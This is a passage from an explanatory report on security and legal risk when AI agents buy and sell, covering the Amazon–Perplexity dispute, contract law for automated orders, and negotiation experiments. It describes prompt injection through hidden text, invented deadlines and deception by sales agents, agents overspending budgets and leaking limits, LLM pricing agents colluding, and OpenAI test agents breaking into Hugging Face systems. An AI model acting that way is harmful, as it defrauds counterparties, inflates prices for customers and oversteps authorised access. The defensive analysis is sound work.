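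The card schemes started with the payment. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard's Agent Pay lets the merchant, its bank (the acquirer) and the shopper's bank (the issuer) each recognise when an agent, rather than the cardholder, made the transaction. In October 2025 Visa introduced a Trusted Agent Protocol, in which agents sign their web requests so that a merchant can tell an approved shopping agent from other automated traffic before checkout.

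| Evidence | What it can establish | For whom | What it leaves open by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart mandate | The shopper approved this basket at this price | Merchant, and issuer in a dispute | Whether the goods match their description |
| Intent mandate | The shopper approved these conditions | Merchant, and issuer in a dispute | Whether the agent applied them as the shopper meant |
| Payment mandate | An agent took part, with or without the shopper present | Issuer and payment network | What the shopper asked for |
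| Recognition under Agent Pay | An agent made the transaction | Merchant, acquirer and issuer | Whether the purchase followed the shopper's instructions |
| Signed request to a merchant under Visa's protocol | The request came from an approved agent | Merchant | Whether the agent has misunderstood or been hijacked |

The intent mandate protects the shopper least of these, but it is also the one that makes an unattended agent useful. If the mandate gives a price and a performer but no date, the agent might buy two tickets for $180 to the right concert on the wrong night. The signature would be valid and the merchant would have delivered what the agent ordered, but the shopper would be left with useless tickets.

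Who bears the loss depends on the card network's dispute rules and consumer law. In the ordinary card system, a shopper who disputes a payment complains to the issuer, which can take the money back from the merchant through the merchant's bank. The merchant usually bears the loss for online purchases that the cardholder never authorised, but the loss usually moves to the issuer if the issuer had authenticated the cardholder. Signed mandates should help a merchant show that the shopper authorised something, but they are less useful in a dispute about exactly what the shopper authorised.

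US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50. But a use is unauthorised only if the person who made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority, and the cardholder got no benefit from it. Congress had in mind a person using somebody else's card. A shopper who has installed an agent and signed an intent mandate will find it hard to argue that the agent had no authority at all. If the agent books the wrong night, the company that supplied it is not normally a party to the card dispute. The shopper would have to claim against that company separately, under terms of service that the company wrote.

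A business that buys servers on invoice has no card issuer to complain to, but it can withhold payment while it disputes the bill. The supplier must then decide whether $16,000 is worth suing over.

### A customer who agrees and a shop that refuses

A shop may refuse to deal with an agent even when a signed mandate proves what the shopper wants. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes the Comet web browser, whose assistant can shop in a customer's Amazon account. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before the release that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products to interact with Amazon's store. Perplexity declined to send an identifying label (a "user-agent string") that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant.

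Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. In March 2026 it won a preliminary injunction, which Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026) say would have temporarily barred the assistant from Amazon's site. The trial court considered Amazon's refusal decisive even if the customers had agreed.

The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction on 4 August 2026. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the decision depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. The assistant takes screenshots on the customer's machine and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site but never communicate directly with Amazon's servers. The judges concluded that the customer had accessed Amazon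 with a tool's help. They distinguished an earlier case in which a company's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook without passing through a user's machine.

According to Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest*, Perplexity had compared the assistant to a browser that fills in a customer's address, while Amazon replied that Perplexity's servers were telling it where to go. The court's answer makes sense for a criminal statute. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, notes the judges' concern that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. But the answer describes the security risk less well. Where screenshots go to Perplexity's servers first, an attacker who took over those servers could steer the customer's session. Amazon would receive requests from the customer's computer and account, although a third company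 chooses the clicks.

The judges also found Amazon's evidence of irreparable harm weak. Amazon had argued, for instance, that the assistant might not choose the best product or price. The judges wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

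The ruling covers only the two anti-hacking laws and the facts then before the court. Cooley points out that an agent with more autonomy, or one whose operator's servers contact the website directly, could lead to a different result. The court left contract and tort claims open, and added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate its users' access through its terms of service.

On 18 August, Yona reports, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, and on 10 September the court left the August ruling in place. Amazon then amended its complaint and now alleges that Perplexity's own servers contradicted something Perplexity had told the appeals court, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. Amazon has also blocked Meta's Muse from its store. Eslinger (2026), in *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*, reported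 that at a hearing on 20 November the trial judge indicated that a claim about tinkering by Perplexity's own employees might be viable.

In the latest ruling, the judge trimmed the amended suit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed, as *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reported on 1 December. Amazon can argue those claims but still has to prove them. After the August decision, much may depend on how requests from each version of the assistant reach Amazon.

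So a customer's consent can, for now, protect an agent's maker from one kind of liability in one part of the United States, but it does not oblige the shop to give the agent access. The customer may also be exposed to legal action. In comments published with McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks whether Amazon could now pursue Perplexity's users instead. He sees no easy answer. If websites can ban agents by contract, people risk legal trouble whenever they fail to check the terms of a site they visit. But a site that has plainly refused access also has a reasonable claim to legal support, especially since it needs the same power against hostile traffic.

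A company that sends out a procurement agent is in the position of Amazon's customer. It can authorise the agent to log in to a supplier's ordering site and still breach the supplier's terms if they forbid agents. It should check the terms before connecting the agent, because the supplier might close the account mid-order. The retailer with the refund desk is in Amazon's position. It would be unwise to rely on anti-hacking law to keep agents out. It can state in its terms which agents it accepts and offer them a separate entrance where they identify themselves, which gives honest operators a reason to have their agents do so.

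### Contracts that nobody read

If the procurement agent has accepted a price of $16,000 and the supplier has shipped the servers, the buyer usually cannot avoid paying just because no person reviewed the order. Contract law has dealt with automated orders for decades. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every US state has adopted, allows two programs to form a contract even if no person knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. The United Nations convention of 2005 on electronic communications in international contracts similarly prevents a party from escaping a contract solely because no person reviewed what the automated systems did.

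These laws remove an objection to the contract's existence, but they give less help to a principal whose program agreed to the wrong thing. The 1999 act lets an individual undo a mistake made while dealing with another party's program, such as a mistyped quantity, if the program offered no chance to correct it and the individual reports it promptly. In a deal between two agents, no individual typed anything, so it is doubtful that this protection applies.

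UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on international trade law, addressed the problem more directly in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in July 2024. Under the model law, the parties can agree on a procedure for deciding to whom an automated system's action is attributed. Without one, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. However, the other party cannot rely on an action if the party using the system could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known this. A model law has no legal force until a country enacts it, but this one shows what many governments could agree on.

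Under these rules the buyer would probably owe the $16,000. The price was ordinary, the credential was valid, and the supplier could not have known about a correction in the buyer's internal system. The result would differ if the agent had agreed to pay $16 million for the same servers, because any supplier would realise something had gone wrong. It would differ even more clearly if the supplier had planted an instruction that made the agent accept.

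Some courts have asked what the programmer actually knew, rather than what the other side should have known. In *Quoine v B2C2*, decided by Singapore's Court of Appeal in 2020, a fault left a cryptocurrency exchange without normal orders, and trading programs made deals at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades the next day, and the court held that it had no right to. To decide whether the side that profited knew of the mistake, the court considered what its programmer knew, mostly when he wrote the program. He had not known that the other side would be mistaken. This approach suits a program with fixed rules but is much harder to apply to a language model, where nobody wrote the step that led to the price and the programmer may never have considered that kind of deal.

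The coffee order resembles *Raffles v Wichelhaus*, an English case of 1864 in which a buyer agreed to take cotton arriving from Bombay on a ship called *Peerless*. Two ships had that name. The buyer meant the one that sailed in October and the seller the one that sailed in December, and the court let the buyer refuse the cotton. If nothing in the record or the companies' past dealings indicates that the order meant bags rather than crates, a court might likewise find that the companies never reached an agreement. The supplier could not then hold the buyer to the order, even with 18 crates already on a ship.

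The option to agree on a procedure for attributing actions may be the most useful part of the model law for these companies. A buyer and a supplier could agree that only an order signed by the buyer's signing program counts as the buyer's act. Nothing the buyer's agent said in the negotiation would then bind the company, even if the agent was working from an outdated limit of $20,000. The buyer has no such agreement with a sales agent that its procurement agent has just found on the open web, so whatever the procurement agent accepts is likely to count as the buyer's own act.

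## Genuine counterparties with opposed interests

If the buyer has to honour whatever its procurement agent accepts, a supplier can profit from that agent's weaknesses without breaking into anything. The supplier's sales agent can hold valid credentials, stay within its authority, follow its instructions and still try to make the buyer pay too much.

If a company's warehouse agent misled its purchasing agent to get a higher internal price, the company as a whole would gain nothing. The security team would treat this as a fault and look for a bad instruction, a software error or an intruder, and repairing the agent would end the conflict. An outside supplier's agent that gets a high price is working as intended, so there is nothing to repair.

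The buyer can't block every move against its interests, because bargaining consists of such moves. It has to decide which ones its security controls should stop.

### Four messages from a sales agent

Suppose a supplier would accept $14,000 for the servers. Its agent opens at $24,000 and claims that only two servers remain, although the warehouse holds 200. It also falsely claims that the marketplace's rules give buyers one minute to accept. Finally, it sends a product sheet containing an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI reading it to accept the price.

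The high price is hard bargaining. The supplier's agent misstates nothing, because $24,000 is its actual asking price. The stock claim is deception, a false statement about the goods. The one-minute rule is also false, but it works mainly by manipulation, rushing the buyer's agent into deciding before it has compared other offers. The white text is prompt injection. It offers no reason to buy, and it works only if the buyer's agent treats the supplier's text as an instruction from its own principal.

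| Message | Kind | What the buyer's own systems can do | What they leave to law or marketplace rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| An opening price of $24,000 | Hard bargaining | Compare other quotes, and refuse | Usually nothing, since a seller may ask what it likes |
| A false claim that two servers remain | Deception | Check the stock with another source | A claim for misrepresentation |
| An invented one-minute rule | Manipulation | Take rules only from the marketplace operator | A ban on inventing rules, and consumer law if the buyer is a consumer |
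| Hidden text that tells an AI to accept | Prompt injection | Strip hidden text, and stop suppliers' text from changing the agent's instructions | Expulsion or a legal claim afterwards |

A security filter should stop the hidden text but let the high price through, because blocking unwelcome prices would also block the negotiation.

No filter can recognise the stock claim as false from its wording, because an honest supplier with two servers left would write the same sentence. The buyer can look for the figure elsewhere, or ask the supplier to include the claim in its signed offer, which would make the buyer's case easier to prove in a later dispute. In common-law countries, a buyer can usually undo a contract it made because of a false statement of fact, even if nobody at the supplier knew the statement was false. This matters because a language model can invent a fact without being told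 to. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the employee marketplace described earlier, produced a harmless example. An agent arranging for somebody to spend a day with a colleague's dog apologised for a slow reply and said it had been busy moving into a new home.

A supplier may set a short deadline for its own offer, and the buyer can decide whether the offer is worth the hurry. But the supplier has no power to set the marketplace's rules. If the buyer's software accepts such rules only from the marketplace operator, an invented one-minute rule has no effect, however convincing it sounds. The European Union's directive on unfair commercial practices bans sellers from falsely stating that an offer will last only a very short time in order to force an immediate decision. But the directive protects consumers, so it would help a shopper more than a company buying servers.

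### Persuasion and injection in a simulated market

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested several of these tactics in a simulated market built at Microsoft. Assistant agents shopped for customers, and service agents represented restaurants or contractors. Each assistant had to find the business that offered all the items and amenities its customer wanted at the lowest price. In one experiment, a business's description contained either honest text or one of five manipulations: fake awards, invented popularity, frightening claims about competitors, a simple injected instruction, or a stronger one written as an emergency override.

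The results varied greatly between models, all of which now have successors. The tactics had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them, though the stronger injection had some effect on Gemini. With GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, injected instructions often redirected all the payments to the manipulative business. Fake awards and false claims of popularity also brought that business more payments from the two small models.

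The stronger injection is hard to classify because it combined an order with false claims. It claimed that one competing restaurant had closed because of an E. coli outbreak and that others were under investigation for fraud, and it ordered agents not to contact them. If a filter removed only the order, an agent that believed the claims might still avoid the competitors. Security controls should stop injected orders, but they may have no way to check whether the claims in a message are true.

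Bansal and colleagues also found a serious weakness that involved no manipulation. Agents accepted the first proposal in 60 to 100 per cent of cases and rarely chose the third, which gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage in most conditions. In the least biased result, GPT-4.1 was choosing among contractors and accepted the first proposal 60 per cent of the time and the third 13 per cent. Sonnet 4.5, which best resisted manipulation, always took the first proposal in some conditions.

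A supplier could gain an advantage with such an agent by answering before its competitors, without inventing a one-minute rule. No filter would flag a prompt and honest offer. The buyer could correct for this with ordinary software that holds all offers until a set time and then shows them to the agent together, in random order, though some offers may expire during the wait.

Collecting more offers can also leave customers worse off. When the search results grew from three businesses to a hundred, customers' total benefit fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o and by 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that unsuitable businesses filled the agents' context and that the agents then accepted bad early proposals. A short list of suitable suppliers is probably safer than an open call.

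### Unequal negotiators

A supplier can also gain simply by having the better model. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models, all now old, negotiate over 50 real products such as electronics, vehicles and houses. Both sides saw the list price, but only the seller's agent was told the wholesale cost. The buyer's budget ranged from 20 per cent above the list price to 20 per cent below the wholesale cost, so the right decision was sometimes to walk away.

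Zhu and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1, a strong negotiator, as the standard and replaced it on one side with a weaker model. Weaker buyers paid 1 to 2 per cent more, and weaker sellers received 7 to 14 per cent less. The comparison uses only 39 cases that all the pairings completed. The paper describes the sellers' shortfall as lost profit, but its figures compare payments, so the percentage fall in profit would be larger. If a seller's costs are $8,000, a 14 per cent cut in a $10,000 price reduces its profit from $2,000 to $600.

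Some agents also broke their instructions. Qwen2.5-7B went over the buyer's budget in 11.8 per cent of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3 per cent. The other seven models did so in 0.4 to 4.8 per cent. As sellers, all nine sometimes accepted less than the wholesale cost.

Cheap models still make this kind of mistake, although newer models have largely stopped. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between agents based on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer that knew the likely demand for a product bargained over quantity and payment with a seller that didn't. The providers' weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, the middle tier in 0.6 per cent and the flagships in none. A company that uses a cheap model because each purchase is small may therefore be exposed to an error that its vendor's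 best model no longer makes.

A stronger model did not always get the larger share. Alibaba's flagship kept only 27 per cent of the gains when it sold to other providers' flagships. The split depended most on the patience specified in each side's instructions, which explained 90 per cent of the variation that the experiment's settings produced. Both agents knew these settings. In a real negotiation, a supplier could try to put the buyer's agent at the same disadvantage by convincing it that time is short, as the invented one-minute rule does.

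Anthropic measured the effect of unequal agents on trades of real goods. It ran four versions of its employee marketplace at once. In two of them, each participant had an even chance of getting an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did, and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was.

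The participants did not notice the gap. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices or the chance of a sale. The participants were colleagues, and Anthropic did not make the market adversarial, so the trial is weak evidence of how large the gap would be between companies trying to exploit it.

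Security teams usually learn about a problem from an alert or a complaint. A company whose agent is the weaker negotiator gets neither, because every login is valid and the person who receives the servers thinks the price was fair. It could find the loss only by comparing its prices with other buyers' or by repeating some negotiations with a different model.

### How a budget leaks

A buyer can lose money because of what its own agent discloses. Zhu and colleagues told buyers' agents not to reveal their budget unless necessary, but many did when the seller's agent asked early in the conversation. Some sellers' agents then based their offers on that budget, even when it was above the list price, and the buyers' agents accepted. Four of the nine models sometimes paid more than the list price when they had a large budget.

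An agent can reveal confidential information without stating it outright. For example, a procurement agent may know that the spending limit is secret and still mention that the finance director must approve anything over $20,000. *MAGPIE* (2025), a test of privacy in negotiations between agents, counts such hints as partial leaks because a capable opponent can use them to infer the rest. It also compares agents that have an explicit list of what to keep private with agents that must work this out from the context.

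The pattern of offers can reveal the limit too. Suppose a buyer's agent offers $12,000, then $14,000, $15,000 and $15,500. Each increase is half the previous one. If the latest offer is *x*, the latest increase is *d* and each increase is a fraction *r* of the one before, the offers approach

*L* = *x* + *d* × *r* / (1 − *r*).

Here *L* is $15,500 + $500, or $16,000. If the agent is slowing down because it is close to its limit, the supplier now knows the limit, although no message contained it.

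*Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) gives the example of a customer whose agent negotiates for health insurance with a secret budget of $3,000. A cryptographic proof stops the insurer from learning the number directly, but the insurer can still infer it from the agent's large early concessions and later plateau. The paper's remedy is to make the agent's concessions partly random. This reduced the accuracy of an opponent's guesses by 43 to 50 per cent, and 90.4 per cent of the negotiations still succeeded. Encryption and access control would not have prevented the leak, because the insurer is meant to receive every offer.

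### Treating every message as hostile

A security team might reply that it doesn't need to sort messages into kinds, because its agent treats everything from outside as hostile. Reid and colleagues similarly advise assuming that any counterparty in an open environment may be adversarial. This is right as a rule about authority. Nothing a supplier writes should change the procurement agent's instructions, its spending limit or its record of the marketplace's rules, even if the supplier is completely honest. Enforcing this rule strictly would defeat both the hidden text and the invented deadline.

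The rule is less useful for facts. The agent can't buy anything without relying on some of what the supplier tells it, such as the price, the delivery date and the specification. An agent that believes every warning about low stock will overpay, but one that dismisses them all will lose the servers when only two really are left and another buyer wants them. How much the agent should check depends on how much harm a mistake would do, and it may need to check less when the supplier has a genuine reputation to protect.

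Suspicion of incoming messages also doesn't prevent the agent's own offers from revealing its limit, correct a preference for whichever offer arrives first, or make a weak model a better negotiator. In these cases, the buyer can lose money even if the supplier's messages are truthful and contain no instructions.

### What the remedies cost

The buyer can keep its real limit out of the agent's context and store it in the program that signs orders. If the limit is $20,000, the buyer might give the agent a target of $16,000. The agent has no higher figure to disclose, and it may bargain harder. Zhu and colleagues found that discounts were almost 9 percentage points larger at the lowest budget than at the highest. But if a supplier cannot go below $17,000, the agent will reject a deal worth $3,000 to the two companies combined. The program could raise the target after several failed rounds, though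 a supplier that learns this will wait for the increase.

A hard spending limit in the signing program stops the over-budget deals that several models made. It has little downside in an ordinary negotiation, but it would block an unusual bargain, such as twice as many servers for $21,000. It does not prevent a bad deal below the limit, such as $19,900 for servers that another supplier sells for $14,000. Liang and Xu recommend automatically checking that each contract is profitable, at least for weaker models. This works well for a shop that knows its resale price, but less well for a company buying servers for its own use.

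Suppliers could also be required to submit offers on a form with fields for price, quantity, delivery date and warranty. Fields that accept only numbers and catalogue codes leave almost no room for persuasion or hidden instructions, but they also prevent a supplier from mentioning that a slightly older model would do the same job for half the price. Bansal and colleagues see this kind of exchange as one of the main benefits of agents, because businesses rarely list every possible configuration.

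The form can also change who gains. When Liang and Xu allowed only numerical offers, the buyer's share of the gains rose from 41.9 to 51.3 per cent with GPT-5-mini, but the split shifted in the seller's favour with Google's middle and flagship models. A buyer should test its own model before agreeing to such a format. The buyer could also let one agent talk freely with suppliers but pass only completed forms to the program that commits money. The conversation could still mislead that agent about which offers to pursue, but injected text would not reach the program.

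Human approval is the remedy most often recommended for high-stakes deals, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that their results support it. It is good at catching absurd orders, but the fairness ratings in Anthropic's trial suggest that it is worse at catching mediocre ones, because people who saw the finished deals did not notice that the weaker agent had done badly. Someone who approves a price of $16,000 should see the competing quotes, and perhaps the messages that led the agent to reject them. Reviewing these takes time, so a company that requires it for every $200 purchase will lose most of the benefit of having an agent.

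Rules of conduct could ban false stock figures, invented marketplace rules and hidden instructions, but they need careful limits and someone to enforce them. A rule that every statement must be true would ban the ordinary bluff "I can't pay more than $15,000". The American Bar Association's model rules for lawyers forbid false statements of material fact, but their commentary notes that estimates of price and claims about an acceptable settlement are not ordinarily taken as statements of material fact. A similar exception for agents would let a buyer hide its limit while still requiring a supplier's claims about stock to be true. Without one, an honest agent could only disclose its limit or refuse to answer when a supplier asked about it.

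### When sellers' agents stop competing

The buyer's best protection against one supplier's agent is usually another supplier. That protection weakens if the suppliers' agents stop undercutting each other. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave each of two competing firms a pricing agent based on GPT-4, now an old model. The agents set prices for 300 rounds in each of 42 runs. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperation. The agents could not exchange messages, but each saw the other's past prices.

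Prices settled above the competitive level, which is the level where neither firm could gain by changing its price alone. A few phrases in the instructions made a large difference. Prices were lower when the instructions included a note that undercutting a competitor typically increases sales. With the version that instead repeated the importance of profit, the firms' combined profits came close to what a monopolist would have earned.

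Fish and colleagues found sentences in the agents' written plans about avoiding a price war. To test whether such plans affected prices, the researchers returned to earlier points in the runs, replaced an agent's plans with one of these sentences, erased its other notes and let it set a new price. Prices rose by about 5 per cent of a monopolist's markup. The effect is small, but it is evidence that plans to avoid a price war helped to cause the high prices. In a revision of August 2026, the researchers report that the main results also hold with GPT-5.2.

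Other recent experiments suggest that the effect depends heavily on the market. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) used agents based on DeepSeek-R1. When two sellers were instructed to pursue long-term profit, prices were 22 per cent above the competitive level. The figure fell to 10 per cent when one seller pursued only short-term profit, and to 7 per cent when one had less data about its competitor's prices. With three long-term sellers it rose to 36 per cent, but it was 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five. Pairing a large model with a smaller one made almost no difference.

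How a company connects the model to its prices can also affect whether prices stay high. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied markets for identical products, where the cheaper seller gets every customer and most pricing algorithms eventually compete profits away. Agents that set a new price every round, using a full history that included the competitor's prices, kept prices high against copies of themselves. Prices moved towards the competitive level when agents worked from summaries and updated their pricing plan only every 25 or 50 rounds. An authority that inspected only the models and their instructions could therefore miss the cause of high prices.

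Agents may also coordinate openly when they can communicate. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a report by Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, on a simulated vending business. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to competing agents in the simulation and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked". In an earlier experiment, reported in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that sold several products divided the market between them without communicating directly.

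Ordinary security relies on a company suffering when its agent misbehaves, which gives it a reason to look for the misbehaviour. Collusion reverses this, because both sellers earn more and their customers pay for it. If the competitive price for the servers is $14,000, a 22 per cent increase costs the buyer another $3,080. Each seller's records show a valid agent that stayed within its permissions and made a good profit. The buyer sees similar quotes from two separate companies, which it would normally take as a sign that the price is fair.

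The sellers may not know what their agents are doing. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a merchant to collude, it answered that it would not, so several merchants could each check in good faith and still end up with inflated prices. They quote a US Justice Department official as saying, "'The model did it' is not compliance." But competition law generally punishes agreements between competitors, and it is unclear whether two programs that only react to each other's prices have made one.

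A seller that noticed the collusion would have little reason to report it. Competition authorities address this problem in human cartels by offering leniency to the first member that confesses. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) considers how to adapt such mechanisms to agents. Leniency works when members know about the cartel and fear that another member will confess first, so it helps much less when neither company has checked for collusion.

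The simplest remedy is to tell the agents not to collude. Keppo and colleagues found that agents based on GPT-5-mini responded to such instructions. However, a seller that instructs its agent this way gives up profit, and a buyer cannot see whether the seller has done so. The buyer can invite more suppliers, since the effect almost disappeared with five, or ask for sealed quotes so that the sellers' agents can't follow each other's prices. Both take more time, and sealed quotes also prevent a supplier from seeing a competitor's offer and beating it.

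A marketplace operator could compare prices across thousands of sales, so it would be better placed than any one buyer to notice the pattern. But an operator that takes a 5 per cent commission earns $854 on servers sold at the inflated price and $700 at the competitive one. Unless the higher price drives away enough buyers, the operator profits from it, as the sellers do, and so has a financial reason not to look for the pattern.

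## Records, testing and incident response across organisations

Even an operator that wanted to investigate a high price would see only the finished sales, because the plans behind the price are in the sellers' logs. In ordinary disputes, too, each company usually holds only part of the evidence.

### One order in two logs

Suppose the procurement agent is buying eight servers, and the sales agent sends it two quotes. The first is $16,000 with delivery in ten days, and the second is $15,200 with delivery in six weeks. The procurement agent replies, "Agreed, please go ahead." The servers have not arrived by the eleventh day. The buyer believes its agent accepted the first quote, but the supplier believes it accepted the second, and each company produces its log.

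| Message | Buyer's log | Supplier's log |
|---|---|---|
| First quote: $16,000, ten days | Received 14:01 | Sent 14:00 |
| Second quote: $15,200, six weeks | No entry | Sent 14:02 |
| "Agreed, please go ahead" | Sent 14:04 | Received 14:05 |

Each log supports the company that kept it. Comparing the two logs shows a little more, even if their clocks disagree, because a message can't arrive before it is sent. The first quote left at 14:00 on the supplier's clock and arrived at 14:01 on the buyer's, so the supplier's clock is at most one minute behind the buyer's. The supplier therefore sent the second quote no later than 14:03 on the buyer's clock, at least a minute before the buyer's agent agreed.

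That assumes neither company has falsified its log, and it still doesn't show whether the second quote arrived. The buyer's software may have lost the quote or filed it under another purchase. The buyer may have deleted it, or the supplier may have added the entry to its own log this morning.

If both companies put the same transaction identifier on every message about this purchase, an investigator can collect the messages without guessing which ones belong together. The gateway proposal by King and colleagues already has both sides record an exchange under the same workflow. The identifier is more useful if each reply also names the message it answers. It would then be clear which quote "Agreed" referred to, which might prevent a dispute. Either company could still edit its own log afterwards, though.

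Signed quotes and acceptances would prevent either company from inventing a message from the other. However, the supplier could still sign a second quote today and claim it was sent last week. To show that a quote arrived, the supplier needs a receipt signed by the buyer's system. The buyer could withhold the receipt, but the supplier would notice within seconds and could treat the quote as undelivered.

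A signature also shows only what a party asserted, not that it was true. The signed first quote proves that the supplier promised delivery in ten days, but it is not evidence that the warehouse had eight servers.

A tamper-evident common log would add an agreed order of events. Software gives each entry a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the entry and the previous fingerprint. If *m*ₙ is the latest message and *H* is the function that calculates fingerprints, then

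*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *m*ₙ).

Anyone who changes or deletes an old entry changes every later fingerprint. If both companies keep a copy of the latest fingerprint, either can detect the change. The log would show that the second quote came before the acceptance, but not that the buyer's agent had read it. The companies could fix this by requiring every acceptance to include the latest fingerprint the agent has seen. The log would then reject an acceptance based on the first quote alone, and the agent would have to check the log again.

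The common log can hold only the messages' fingerprints, while each company keeps the text and produces it only in a dispute. However, an outsider may be able to work out a short message from its fingerprint. If the message contains only a price in whole dollars up to $20,000, the outsider can calculate all 20,000 possible fingerprints and find the one that matches. Adding a long random number to each message before calculating its fingerprint prevents this. The log will still omit anything the companies never put in it, such as a phone call in which two managers changed the delivery date.

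### Two agents that pass their own tests

Companies would rather find such problems before they place an order. Suppose the buyer's agent resends an order if it gets no confirmation within 60 seconds, which is sensible because messages get lost. The supplier's agent takes 90 seconds to confirm a large order and treats every order it receives as new, so it would process a large order twice. Neither company's tests would catch this, because the buyer tests with a simulated supplier that confirms in ten seconds and the supplier tests with a simulated buyer that sends each order once.

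Both agents pass. When they meet, the buyer's agent repeats its $16,000 order after a minute, and the supplier ships sixteen servers for $32,000.

The buyer's test showed that its agent is safe if the supplier confirms within 60 seconds. The supplier's test showed that its agent is safe if the buyer never repeats an order. Both results are correct, but each agent breaks the condition that the other's safety depends on. A $20,000 limit on total spending would stop the second order here, but not if each order cost $9,000. With a shared transaction identifier, the supplier's agent could recognise the second message as a repeat.

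A more serious interaction occurred in July 2026, when agents in separate OpenAI cybersecurity tests exchanged messages through a shared software service. Between them, they broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI warns in its technical report on the incident that agents can combine weaknesses into routes that "may not be apparent when individual weaknesses are assessed separately". One company ran all these agents, so it could at least examine every run afterwards.

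The same report is a reason for caution when a supplier says its agent uses a well-tested model. OpenAI measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during one of these tests, and found that the tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. OpenAI made this measurement itself, after the incident. If it is roughly right, a test of a model is little guide to how an agent that another company has built from it will behave.

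A buyer can test with simulated counterparties or, if the supplier agrees, in a shared environment where the real agents trade with pretend money and stock. Simulation is cheap and private, and the buyer can run thousands of negotiations overnight, including some with dishonest suppliers, a role no real company would volunteer to play. But a coffee buyer that counts in bags will probably build a simulated seller that also counts in bags, so the test will miss the confusion that arises when the real seller counts in crates.

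Testing in a shared environment would be much more likely to reveal that error. It would also let the supplier learn how the buyer's agent makes concessions by negotiating with it repeatedly. The companies could limit the number of runs, use invented spending limits, or have a neutral operator report only the failures. None of these measures would stop a supplier from testing a better-behaved agent than the one it later uses.

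Updates also increase the number of joint tests needed. If fifty buyers and fifty suppliers each update their agent once a month, and test every update with all fifty possible partners, they need 5,000 joint tests a month. Testing each update against one reference agent that the marketplace maintains would reduce this to 100. The reference agent would still be a simulation, but all the companies would test against the same assumptions. Tests in pairs would also miss the problem with the three lenders, whose joint limit fails only when one borrower deals with several of them.

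Joint testing is still a research problem. Reid and colleagues say the controls they recommend are limited partly by a lack of methods for evaluating several agents together. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has a programme called Scaling Trust, which aims to let agents negotiate securely and verify each other's claims. Its plans include an arena for testing agents under attack. Researchers could use such an arena to compare methods of protection, but a buyer would still need to test its own agent with its supplier's. Microsoft's simulated market and Anthropic's employee marketplace don't meet that need either, because a single company administered each.

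### Four days to match two investigations

When tests miss a failure, somebody has to notice it, work out whose agent is responsible and stop that agent. In two cases from 2026, one organisation's agents entered another's systems. Both were intrusions rather than agreed transactions, so they are poor evidence of how a negotiation goes wrong, but they are more useful for studying how organisations trace an agent and notify each other.

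On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its production infrastructure. The company did not know whose agents they were, and it promised to contact any affected parties directly. According to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*, Hugging Face had also not determined which language model the agents ran on.

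OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring alert on 19 July pointed to unexpected behaviour in one of its cybersecurity tests, with no sign of a link to Hugging Face. On 20 July, its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved from an account that the agents had used at a third company. When they contacted Hugging Face again, it replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials. Hugging Face's own investigation had also found the third company's account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible and disclosed this publicly on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

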